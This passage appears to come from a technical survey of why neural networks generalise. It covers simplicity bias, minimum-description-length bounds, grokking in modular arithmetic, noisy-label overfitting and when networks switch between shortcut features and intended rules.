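That fixes 1,043 numbers. The other 20,958 can have any values, because they belong to hidden units that don't affect the output. So p is at least 16^(−1,043), and about 29,000 examples are enough for an error rate below 10% with 99% confidence. A standard bound that counts all of the student's weights would require about 610,000.

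The theorem gives one source of simplicity bias. A function that needs few hidden units leaves more of the student's weights free, so more settings of the weights compute it. Buzaglo and colleagues also show that, among students that fit the examples, the share with high error shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. "Simple" here means computable by a narrow network, which is a different measure from those based on compression and weight size.

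With 100 labels, the theorem guarantees very little. Even at 90% confidence, it ensures an error rate below 10% only if the teacher's function comes up in more than a third of all random draws. The theorem describes networks chosen at random from those that fit the labels, so it applies to gradient descent only to the extent that gradient descent gives the same results as random choice. Like the guarantee for a separate test set, it doesn't cover kinds of input that the data source never produces.

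### The lowest-degree rule

Emmanuel Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues studied exactly these missing inputs in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023). Their inputs are strings of variables that equal 1 or −1. Suppose the intended rule is x₁ times x₂, but x₂ is 1 in every training example. Then x₁x₂ and x₁ agree on all the labels. So does any mixture of the form

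(1 − c)·x₁ + c·x₁x₂

When x₂ is −1, this mixture equals (1 − 2c)·x₁. With c = 1 it is the intended rule. With c = 0 it is x₁, which has the wrong sign on every input where x₂ is −1.

Any function of such strings can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different variables. The degree of the function is the number of variables in its longest product, so x₁ has degree 1 and x₁x₂ has degree 2. The minimum-degree interpolator is the fitting function with the least weight on the longest products, then on the next longest, and so on. In this example, it is x₁.

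Abbe and colleagues gave proofs and experimental evidence that several kinds of network learn this interpolator or something close to it. These networks include some transformers, random features models (in which only the last layer trains) and diagonal linear networks (a very simple type that is easy to analyse). Networks trained with larger steps, and some very wide networks, learned what the paper calls leaky solutions, which put most of their weight on low-degree products and some on higher-degree ones. In the example, this corresponds to a c somewhat above 0.

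In the three-bit table from the beginning, this preference gives the intended answer. When 0 and 1 are written as −1 and 1, "the first bit" has degree 1, and the other seven rules that fit the five labels have degree 2 or 3.

A preference for low-degree functions can fail badly on parity, which for three variables, each 1 or −1, is the product x₁x₂x₃. If the training examples are only the four strings with at most one −1, the degree-1 formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 fits them all. But on a string with two −1s, it gives −3, while the product is 1. Abbe and colleagues use this kind of substitution of a lower-degree formula to explain why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones.

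Parity was also difficult in some of the experiments by Mingard and colleagues. With five-bit strings and 16 labels, the strongly biased networks did worse than chance on the remaining strings. With seven-bit strings and 100 labels, they learned parity well. The researchers think this may be partly because a larger share of the strings was labelled. With 128-bit strings, networks with σ of 1 or 2 learned to output the first bit, but none learned the parity of all 128 bits, even from 16,384 labels.

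### Changing the activation function

The activation function is the curve that each unit applies to its weighted sum, such as ReLU or tanh. Earlier work on the seven-bit problem showed that tanh networks can lose much of their simplicity bias when the weights are large, while ReLU networks keep it. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used a computer to search for activation functions that suit a particular task.

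They described each candidate activation function by its values at about 50 points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve the network's predictions on held-back examples. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data so that the resulting function would also work in later training runs. They measured how complicated a trained network was by following its output along straight lines between training inputs and adding up all the rises and falls.

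For image classification, the search improved very little on ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it found a smooth version that closely resembles the widely used activation function GELU. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like functions that look nothing like ReLU but performed about as well.

Teney and colleagues got different results when they used the same images but had the networks output the class number as a quantity, such as 7.0 for a picture of a 7, and rounded it to the nearest class. ReLU networks were much less accurate at this than at ordinary classification. The learned activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complicated functions. Ordinary classification showed no such relation between complexity and accuracy.

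Teney and colleagues found a similar result with tables of data. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, which is hard to learn for a network biased towards gradual changes. On 16 such datasets, standard ReLU networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, which split the data using one column at a time. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees' accuracy, and sometimes exceeded it when a separate function was also learned for each input column.

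They also report benefits in two other settings. When images had more than one feature that predicted the labels, networks with different activation functions relied on different features. On some arithmetic tasks, new activation functions removed grokking, in which a network fits its training labels early but generalises only much later.

These findings are compatible with the seven-bit experiment, since both show that the bias depends on the network's design and that changing the bias changes what the network learns. They count against treating simplicity bias as a fixed property of neural networks or as an advantage on every task. The bias also involves more than complexity. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Teney and colleagues found that networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy even when the functions they learned were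 equally complex.

Searching for a better bias also requires enough labelled examples to train networks repeatedly on one part of the data and test them on another. Someone with only a handful of labels will usually have to accept the bias of a standard design.

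## When the simplest fitting function is the right one

Training by gradient descent favours simple functions only to some degree. An idealised learner could instead always return the fitting function with the shortest description, and for this learner one can prove how often the answer will be right. Sourav Chatterjee and Timothy Sudijono do so in the March 2026 version of *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*. If a short program produced the labels, the shortest network that fits them has an error rate on new inputs of roughly

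(description length of a network that runs the program) / (number of labels)

up to a constant factor.

### Why the shortest network gets most answers right

The programs use a small language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, "if" statements and loops. Chatterjee and Sudijono turn each program into a ReLU network that gives the same output for every input from 1 to N. Each variable becomes a unit and each statement becomes a few layers. To test whether a whole number x is 0, for example, the network computes

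max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, x)

which equals 1 when x is 0 and 0 for every other whole number. A loop becomes one block of layers repeated many times.

The description length of a network is the number of symbols needed to write out its weights in a ten-symbol alphabet. A repeated stretch counts only once, plus a few symbols for the number of repetitions. For a program with L statements and V variables, none of which ever exceeds B, the network's description length is at most a constant times L³V²·ln B. Call this limit s. The proof then counts networks:

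1. Each symbol has ten possible values, so there are only about 10^s networks with a description of at most s symbols.
2. Take any two of these networks that disagree on at least a share ε of the inputs. The chance that they agree on n independently drawn inputs is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn).
3. There are fewer than about 10^(2s) pairs, so the chance that any such pair agrees on all n training inputs is at most about 10^(2s)·e^(−εn). This becomes tiny once n is well above 4.6·s/ε.
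4. The network built from the program fits every label, and its description has at most s symbols. The shortest fitting network can't have a longer description than that, so both networks are among those counted in step 1, and they agree on all n training inputs.
5. Unless the unlikely event in step 3 has happened, the two networks therefore disagree on less than a share ε of all inputs.

The learner doesn't need to know the program or even its length. If several networks tie for the shortest description, the result holds for all of them.

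### Prime numbers up to a million

Suppose the inputs are random whole numbers from 1 to N, labelled 1 if prime and 0 otherwise. A program can test whether a number is prime by multiplying every pair of smaller numbers from 2 upwards and checking whether any product equals it. Chatterjee and Sudijono's version has 11 statements and 9 variables, with values up to N². Since the program stays the same as N grows, the shortest network that fits n labelled examples has an error rate, averaged over random training sets, of at most a constant times (ln N)/n.

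A low error rate is easy to achieve here because primes are rare. Only 78,498 of the first million numbers are prime, so a function that always answers "not prime" is wrong 7.8% of the time. For large N, this error rate is close to 1/ln N. For ln N / n to be lower than that, n has to be above (ln N)², and a clear improvement requires n to be well above it. For N = 1,000,000, ln N is about 13.8 and (ln N)² is about 191. A lookup table with 191 entries would cover only 0.02% of the million numbers.

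The figure of 191 leaves out the constant, and Chatterjee and Sudijono don't give its value. Their full bound contains L³V²·ln B, which for this program is 1,331 × 81 × 27.6, or about 3 million. Even if the remaining constant were 1, the bound would beat always answering "not prime" only with about 38 million labels, and there are only a million numbers to label. The rough estimates in the proof would put the constant in the hundreds, though Chatterjee and Sudijono expect a more careful count to lower the bound.

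The theorem is more useful for showing how many more labels are needed as the range of numbers grows. If the constant were 1, the numbers up to a trillion would need about 158 million labels, or less than 0.02% of the range.

No practical learner is known to achieve this. Chatterjee and Sudijono offer no way to find the fitting network with the shortest description except brute-force search, and they prove nothing about networks trained by gradient descent. A network with a short description can also be too large to build. Their construction repeats the block for each loop N² + 1 times, and the primality program has three nested loops because it multiplies by repeated addition. For N = 1,000,000, the network would have more than 10^36 layers. The fitting network with the shortest description might be a different one, but their definition doesn't limit its size.

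Like the earlier guarantees, this one covers only new inputs from the training distribution. Chatterjee and Sudijono point out that if none of the training numbers is prime, the shortest fitting network outputs 0 for every input. If the training distribution never produces primes, that network makes no errors on new inputs from it, but it misclassifies every prime.

A small set of labelled numbers can contain no primes by chance. This happens in about one in five random sets of 20 numbers up to a million. A random set of 100 contains about eight primes on average, but a network that labels every number composite except those eight would probably still have a shorter description than one that tests for primality.

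### Strings longer than any in training

The simplest fitting function can be right about inputs longer than any in the training set. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) study a learner that has labels for every string of 0s and 1s up to some length and returns the least complex function that fits them. They ask how long the labelled strings must be for that function to be correct on strings of every length.

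They prove that no other learner can guarantee success for every target function of complexity at most c with shorter strings. If two such functions agree on all the labelled strings, no learner can tell which is the target, so whichever it picks, it would be wrong if the target were the other.

Suppose the labelled strings are long enough that any two functions of complexity at most c differ on at least one of them. The labels then rule out every other function that is at least as simple as the target, so the target is the simplest function that fits.

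How long the labelled strings need to be depends on the type of function. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. If the target is an automaton with c states, labels for all strings up to length 2c − 2 are enough to identify it, provided the learner prefers automata with few states. Parity needs two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number, so the seven strings of length 0, 1 and 2 determine it for strings of any length. The networks that Mingard and colleagues trained had a different bias and never learned the parity of 128 bits.

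Even for automata, the required number of labels grows quickly. A target with ten states needs labels for all 524,287 strings up to length 18. For context-free grammars, which can describe patterns such as nested brackets, no program can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the grammar. If one could, a program could also decide whether two grammars produce the same strings by comparing them up to that length, but no program can decide this for every pair of grammars.

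Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their learner is impractical for most types of function. Even finding the smallest automaton that fits the examples is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Does simplicity explain why a network generalises?

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling a fitted network "simple" doesn't explain why it does well on new inputs. They distinguish the simplicity of a class of functions from the simplicity of one function. In classical statistical learning theory, a class is simple if it can't fit many different patterns of labels. If a learner is restricted to such a class, its error on new inputs will, with high probability, be close to its training error.

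This guarantee holds for a short list of very complicated functions just as it does for an equally short list of simple ones. A class of simple-looking functions can also be too flexible for the guarantee to hold. The family sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, α, yet there are sets of points of any size on which it can fit any pattern of labels with a suitable choice of α.

Explanations of deep learning usually appeal to the simplicity of single functions, measured, for example, by a low norm or a short description. Belkin describes a preference for the smoothest fitting function as a very pure form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such measures depend on the language used to describe the functions. They also say they know of no theorem linking these measures to good generalisation,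 as classical theory does for the simplicity of classes of functions. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an accepted principle.

The shortest-network theorem concerns the description length of a single fitted network, but the only property of short networks its proof uses is that there are few of them. As in the proof by Buzaglo and colleagues, the same argument works for any list of functions fixed in advance, even one that starts with the most convoluted. A learner that returned the first function on the list to fit all n examples would have an error rate of about ln(k)/n, up to a constant, where k is the position of the true function. The theorem is useful when the true function comes early in the list, and Chatterjee and Sudijono ensure this by assuming that a short program produced the labels.

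So the theorem supports the critique's main point. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly say that existing guarantees for compressed networks are tight only if a highly compressible network can fit the data.

The critique has less force once someone has found a short description. Suppose a person fixes a code for describing networks, collects 10,000 labelled examples and then finds a network with a 500-bit description that fits them all. There are 2^500 descriptions of that length. By the same kind of counting, the chance that any of them gives a network that fits all the labels but has an error rate above 3.5% on new examples is less than 1%. This calculation assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source, but nothing about how the labels were produced. If the labels were random, almost certainly no network with so short a description would fit them, so finding one is evidence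 that the data are simple in that code.

A hundred labels provide much less evidence. They can guarantee an error rate below 10% with the same confidence only if the function's description is no longer than about 8 bits.

For prime numbers, we know that a short program exists. For photographs of cats and dogs, nobody has written one, so the assumption needs some other support. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible sources:

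- The world itself might be simple. They find this too strong to take for granted, and they note that the success of machine learning can't be the evidence for it if it is also meant to explain that success.
- People collect, sort and label data in ways that may leave simple patterns for a network to find. This seems more plausible for a curated image collection than for text copied from the internet.
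- Particular kinds of data might have a structure that suits particular networks. Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue this for photographs, based on the statistical relationships between their parts.

The last option gives up on a general principle, because it needs a separate justification for each kind of data. It fits best with the finding by Teney and colleagues that the most useful activation function, and with it the most useful degree of simplicity bias, varies by task.

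### When some labels are wrong

The guarantees so far assume that every label is correct. If some labels are wrong, an interpolator has to reproduce the mistakes, and its training error no longer indicates how well it will do on new labels. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong at random. Even the true rule then has an error rate of 10% on new labels, while the interpolator's training error is zero. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the gap between the interpolator's training error and its error on new labels is therefore at least 10 percentage points, no matter how much data it is trained on.

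Mallinar and colleagues (2022) classified overfitting by what happens to the interpolator's error as the number of labels grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest that any function could achieve, tempered if it settles above that level but well below the error of a trivial guess, and catastrophic if it ends up no lower than the error of a trivial guess.

In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) prove that choosing the smallest network that fits the training labels leads to tempered rather than benign overfitting. Their result covers networks whose weights and unit outputs are all 0 or 1, and "smallest" means having the fewest weights for the network's depth. A fixed teacher network supplies the true rule, and random noise flips some of the labels. If the noise flips 10% of the labels independently of the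 inputs, then with enough labels the smallest network disagrees with the true rule on about 10% of new inputs, and therefore with about 18% of new noisy labels. If the noise can depend on the inputs, the upper limit on disagreement with new noisy labels rises to about 28%. Randomly drawn fitting networks do about as well as the smallest one.

These results apply only when there are many more labels than the square of the number of input bits. For 100-bit strings, that means far more than 10,000 labels.

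The proof suggests why the mistakes spread to new inputs. Harel and colleagues build a small fitting network from two parts. One part copies the teacher, and the other records which training labels are wrong so that the network can flip the teacher's answer on those examples. Identifying one wrongly labelled example among all possible 100-bit strings could take up to 100 bits. Distinguishing it from only the other training examples takes fewer, about 4.7 bits per wrong label when 10% of the labels are wrong.

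The smaller record of mistakes can give any output on inputs outside the training set. Wherever it indicates a mistake on one of these inputs, the network changes a right answer to a wrong one. A preference for small networks favours this record, which is probably why the smallest network makes errors that a longer list of exact exceptions would avoid.

Chatterjee and Sudijono also prove a version of their theorem for wrong labels, but the bound is loose. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, in any pattern, the bound on the error is ρ times a factor that grows with ln N, plus a term that shrinks as the number of labels grows. For primes, the factor is 1 + 8c·ln N, with c another unspecified constant. If c were 1, the factor would be about 111 for numbers up to a million, so the bound would be useless with even 1% of the labels wrong.

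Mistakes that follow a short rule are a separate problem. If a labeller marks every number ending in 1 as prime, the shortest network that fits the labels can encode that rule once and repeat the mistake on every new number ending in 1. More labels from the same person would not correct this, because they would follow the same rule.

### What a learner stores and what it expresses

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, asks why learners that all memorise the same wrong labels can differ so much on new inputs. Storage, the first of two quantities he distinguishes, is the information about the training labels that is recoverable from the trained model, beyond what the training inputs already reveal. Interpolators can all reproduce their training labels, so they all store the same amount, and storage can't distinguish those that predict well on new inputs from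 those that don't.

Expression concerns new inputs. Suppose someone retrains the learner many times, each time on a fresh random sample, and records its answer to the same new input. If q(k) is the share of runs that give the answer k, the expressed information at that input is

V = −Σ q(k)·log₂ q(k)

V is 0 if every run gives the same answer. With two possible answers, it reaches 1 bit if they are equally common. A V of 0.66 bits then means that about 17% of the runs give the less common answer.

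Nikolaou compares five learners on an artificial task. Each input has one useful feature, a whole number from 0 to 7, and 16 random bits unrelated to the label. The correct label is 1 if the feature is 4 or more. Noise flips the label with probability 20% if the feature is even and 10% if it is odd, so even the best possible function fails to match 15% of new labels. With 4,096 training examples, all five learners fit about 99.9% of the training labels, and each stores about 2,437 bits of label noise.

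| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Error above the best possible (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 12.5 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1 |

A random forest combines many decision trees trained on different random parts of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training example, so if that label is wrong, the answer is wrong too. Memorise-and-smooth returns the stored label if the exact input is in the training data, and otherwise takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the useful feature. New inputs almost never match a stored one, so the memorised mistakes hardly ever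 affect its answers.

Nikolaou built memorise-and-smooth for this demonstration and designed it with the knowledge of which feature matters. It shows that benign overfitting is possible, but not that an ordinary learner would find the right feature. None of the five is a neural network.

The example also shows that an accurate function need not be simple. Memorise-and-smooth is the most accurate of the five, but the function it computes would take a long description because it has about 600 arbitrary exceptions, one for each wrong training label. These exceptions do no harm because each applies to a single input.

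Nikolaou proves that any learner's error above the best possible depends on the expressed information and on how often the learner's most common answer is wrong. This suggests a way to choose between learners when labels are too scarce to set some aside for testing. One can train each learner separately on two halves of the labelled data, then pick the learner whose two versions disagree least on unlabelled inputs. On 15 real datasets with label noise, the gap between the chosen learner and the best available one was 60% smaller with this method than with a held-out set.

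The method can't detect an error that every version makes. A learner that calls every number "not prime" provides no information, and its two halves never disagree. Two cow detectors that both learned to look for grass would never disagree either.

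## How the number of labels changes what is learned

A network can reproduce every label either by storing the answers or by computing the rule behind them, and the number of labels can determine which it learns to do. Researchers have studied this most closely with modular addition, where a + b is the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by p. This is addition on a clock with p hours, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. When p is 113, the table of all sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, few enough to test a network on every entry left out of training.

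The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 7 comes between 6 and 8. Storing one answer takes about 6.8 bits (log₂ 113) and doesn't help predict missing entries, except perhaps the one with a and b swapped, since a + b = b + a. The rule fills in the whole table and takes about one line of code, however many entries are labelled.

### Generalising long after a perfect fit

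In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables like this one. Their best-known run used division on a clock with 97 hours, with half of the table as training examples. The network fitted its training entries almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but at 10,000 steps it had still only memorised them. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of that half right. They called this late generalisation grokking.

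Networks took much longer to generalise when they had fewer labels. One of the tables they learned gave the result of combining any two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. When 25% to 30% of its entries were labelled, removing the labels from another 1% of the entries lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the median time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training labels hardly changed.

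With larger training sets, accuracy on the training entries and on the rest tended to rise together, without the delay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 1,882 of the 9,409 entries for addition on a 97-hour clock because the delay disappears with larger shares. For the operation x³ + xy² + y on a 97-hour clock, however, Power and colleagues' networks never generalised in the time allowed, even with labels for 95% of the table.

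### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes after it has generalised. They trained a transformer with one layer on 30% of the table for 113 hours, about 3,830 entries, with weight decay. The trained network adds by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns a and b into angles, 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, for some whole number k called the frequency. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
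2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x·cos y + cos x·sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The score is highest for the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 2 is at 60°.

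A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With 113 hours and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer off by one scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%. These results are much stronger evidence than test accuracy because they show how the network produces its answers.

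It also let them follow the mechanism during training. In the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training examples), the network memorised the training answers. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation mechanism that implements the rule grew, and the training answers came to depend on it, but the test loss stayed flat. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly fell.

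More recent work has found the same method elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the account to a transformer that learns multiplication. On a clock with a prime number of hours, every number except 0 is a power of a single number, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. With 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The transformer uses this fact to reduce multiplication to addition. Its algorithm had seemed much messier only because earlier researchers had analysed its internal structure with the frequencies that suit addition.

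Some networks generalise on these tables without using rotation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites a 2023 result that networks without attention, the component transformers use to combine information from different positions, can use algorithms that don't depend on the trigonometric identities. Two networks can therefore get every entry in the table right while computing the answers differently.

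### What storing costs

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason for the switch from storing answers to computing them. A classifier gives every possible answer a score. Even after the network gets all the training answers right, raising the scores of the correct answers lowers the loss, because the network becomes more confident. Larger scores usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. They call a mechanism efficient if it produces large scores with a small parameter norm.

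Storing the answers takes a larger weight norm as labels are added, because the network has to hold each new answer. The rotation mechanism already gives the right answer for a new entry, so the norm it needs stays the same. Storing should therefore need a smaller norm than the rotation mechanism when there are very few labels, and a larger one when there are many. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size. They argue that it shouldn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, because the strength doesn't affect which mechanism needs the smaller norm.

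Efficiency explains which mechanism the network ends up using, but explaining the delay before test loss falls also requires assuming that the rule is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two ready-made lookup tables, one correct on every entry and the other only on the training entries. The test loss fell after a delay when the fully correct table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. It fell at once when both strengthened equally fast, and never fell when the fully correct table was less efficient.

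They also measured the norm that real networks needed to produce scores of a given size. A network can only memorize random labels, and networks trained on more of them needed a larger norm. Networks that relied on the rotation mechanism did not need a larger norm for a larger dataset. The measurements varied a great deal with the random starting weights, probably because a network can implement the same algorithm in many ways, some more efficient than others.

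### Taking labels away

If this account is right, a network that has already learned the rule should lose it when the number of labels falls below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table for 113 hours, until the networks got every entry right, then continued training them on a small part of it. They tested seven sizes for this part, between 390 and 1,494 entries, with ten runs for each.

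With the smallest training sets, accuracy on the entire table collapsed, although the networks still got every training entry right. With intermediate sets, accuracy settled at a middling level. As the researchers had predicted, accuracy dropped at nearly the same training set size regardless of the strength of the weight decay. They called this drop ungrokking and found it in many other arithmetic and permutation tasks.

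Every label in the smaller sets was correct, and the rule the network already had fitted all of them. Training still replaced the rule with memorized answers, apparently because storing a few hundred answers requires a smaller weight norm than the rule does. This experiment is strong evidence that a network can lose the right rule even when no label contradicts it.

Varma and colleagues also trained networks from scratch near the critical dataset size to see whether any would generalise only partially, which their theory allowed but didn't require. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 labels, at least six clearly ended with partial generalisation. Others only paused there, including one with 1,532 labels that stayed at about 55% accuracy for ten million epochs before reaching 100%.

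The critical size depends on the network's starting weights. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 labels, while networks that had already learned the full table kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call their own concept of a critical size oversimplified.

### Whether the weight norm is the cause

Weight decay is central to this explanation, yet the famous run by Power and colleagues used none. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their networks without weight decay or some other regularisation. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent also tends towards efficient mechanisms, though less strongly than weight decay does.

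An earlier explanation also relied on the norm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, argued that networks can fit the training labels at any sufficiently large norm but do well on new inputs only when the norm is in a middle range. A network that starts with a large norm therefore memorises first and generalises when its weights shrink. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks.

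Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this idea by controlling the norm. Without intervention, their networks generalised when the norm had fallen to nearly the same value, within 1 to 2%, whether 30% or 65% of the table had labels. The researchers then rescaled the weights after every training step to hold the norm at a chosen level between 85% and 115% of that value. The networks still generalised, so generalising doesn't require that exact value, but holding the norm 10% above it roughly doubled the time they took.

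This is evidence that the norm affects when a network generalises. It also seems compatible with the efficiency account, since a network with a fixed norm still gets larger scores from the more efficient mechanism. But the result is about timing, so it doesn't show that there is a critical number of labels. The effect changed when Truong and colleagues added layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in large transformers, because the size of the weights then no longer determines the size of the outputs.

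Other researchers deny that the norm is the cause. Truong and colleagues recount that Golechha observed grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was rising. Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking by penalising properties other than the norm, such as a lack of sparsity. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) attributes grokking to the shape of the loss, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats it as a race between memorising and generalising.

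Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking outside neural networks, in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions. They suggest that it could occur in any model whose search depends on both error and complexity. If so, Varma and colleagues may be right about the competition between storing and computing even if parameter norm is the wrong measure of complexity for many networks.

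### Shortcuts are rules too

A network that relies on stored answers is easy to detect because it fails on fresh examples from the same source. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the training labels but isn't what the labels were meant to convey. A network that relies on one can pass this test, as a cow detector can by recognising grass. Marty and colleagues give the example of photographs labelled as water birds or land birds, where the background is a shortcut because most of the water birds appear in front of water.

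The two-part code gives a way to calculate when a learner should give up such a shortcut. Let L be the number of bits needed to describe a model. Let D be its excess bits per label, which is how many more bits a label takes with this model's predictions than with the true probabilities. For N labels, the model's total cost is

L + N·D

plus the unavoidable cost of randomness in the labels, which is the same for every model. An idealised learner picks the model with the lowest total. The shortcut and the intended rule cost the same when

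L_shortcut + N·D_shortcut = L_rule + N·D_rule

Solving for N gives the switching point:

N* = (L_rule − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_rule)

Suppose the shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and the rule takes 2,000, a gap of 1,800 bits. The rule predicts every label perfectly, while the shortcut needs 0.1 extra bits per label. The switching point is then 1,800 / 0.1 = 18,000 labels.

| Labels | Total cost of the shortcut (bits) | Total cost of the rule (bits) | Cheaper |
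|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 210 | 2,000 | shortcut |
| 1,000 | 300 | 2,000 | shortcut |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | equal |
| 50,000 | 5,200 | 2,000 | rule |

The excess is 0.1 bits when the shortcut is wrong on about 1.3% of the labelled examples. If people collected more water birds on land, so that the shortcut was wrong on 11% of the examples, the excess would rise to 0.5 bits and the switching point would fall to 3,600. Changing which examples are labelled can therefore take far less effort than labelling more of the same kind.

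If the shortcut never fails in the training data, the denominator is 0 and no number of labels is enough. Even with a million photographs of cows on grass, the idealised learner will learn "grass" rather than "cow" if "grass" is simpler. Similarly, more of the same training can't distinguish between goals that always earned the same reward, such as reaching the coin and reaching its usual location.

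The formula can also apply to an interpolator, which fits every training label, because it could use the shortcut and store the exceptions. For a shortcut that is wrong 1.3% of the time, a list of exceptions among N examples takes about 0.1·N bits, the same as the extra bits the formula counts for the shortcut's errors. The competition then resembles the one in the addition tables, between a solution whose size grows with every label and one whose size is larger but fixed. Varma and colleagues measure size by parameter norm, while Marty and colleagues measure it in bits.

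### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested this account on a task where networks could predict the label in several ways. The networks were given 32 by 32 pixel images of handwritten digits and had to classify whether each digit was at least 5. Every digit was red or green.

In the first experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right label, while the colour matched the label in 75% of images. Colour is simpler to learn, but at that match rate it needs about 0.81 more bits per label than shape does. If shape took 1,800 more bits to learn than colour, the network would switch from colour to shape after about 2,200 labels.

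To predict the actual switch, Marty and colleagues had to estimate L for each feature. They trained networks on images in which only that feature carried information about the label, and used the prequential code to count the bits used while the network was still learning. They then trained new networks on the original images with different numbers of labels, and checked which feature each network relied on. In one check, they shuffled a single feature across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. In another, they tested the networks on images in which only one feature still predicted the label.

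The networks relied on colour when they had few labels and on shape when they had many. The change came at about the predicted number of labels, but it was gradual, and networks near the switching point used both features. Across all versions of the task that Marty and colleagues tried, including those with watermarks, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

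That agreement is impressive, but the prediction partly relies on what it is meant to explain. The estimate of L comes from how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature alone, so the experiment mainly shows that those separate learning speeds predict which feature a network favours when both are present. This result is useful and not obvious in advance, but it doesn't show that networks would favour the feature with the shorter computer program. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and Marty and colleagues note that real tasks have many partly predictive features that interact.

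### When more labels make a network less robust

In the second experiment, Marty and colleagues made the intended rule less reliable by flipping 15% of the labels, so the digit's shape could predict at most 85% of them. The images came from two equally common environments. In one, green meant a label of 0 and red meant 1, and in the other the colours had the opposite meaning, so colour alone did not help predict the label.

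A watermark in the last column of pixels revealed the environment. Each environment had its own set of 50 random patterns, so a network that memorised all 100 could tell how to read the colour. The colours followed the flipped labels, so this method could predict every label, including the wrong ones. It would fail in a new environment with different watermarks.

Here the intended rule is the simpler option. At intermediate numbers of labels, the networks relied mostly on the digit's shape. With more labels, they switched to the watermarks and colours, and their accuracy fell on images where only the shape predicted the label. Increasing the number of watermark patterns delayed the switch, because the networks had more to memorise.

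Marty and colleagues conclude that there can be a limited range of label counts in which a network learns the intended rule. For example, suppose the shortcut, the rule and the watermark method take 200, 2,000 and 20,000 bits to describe, plus 0.7, 0.6 and 0 excess bits per label. The rule has a smaller total than the shortcut above 18,000 labels, and the watermark method has a smaller total than the rule above 30,000, so the rule has the smallest total only between those two numbers.

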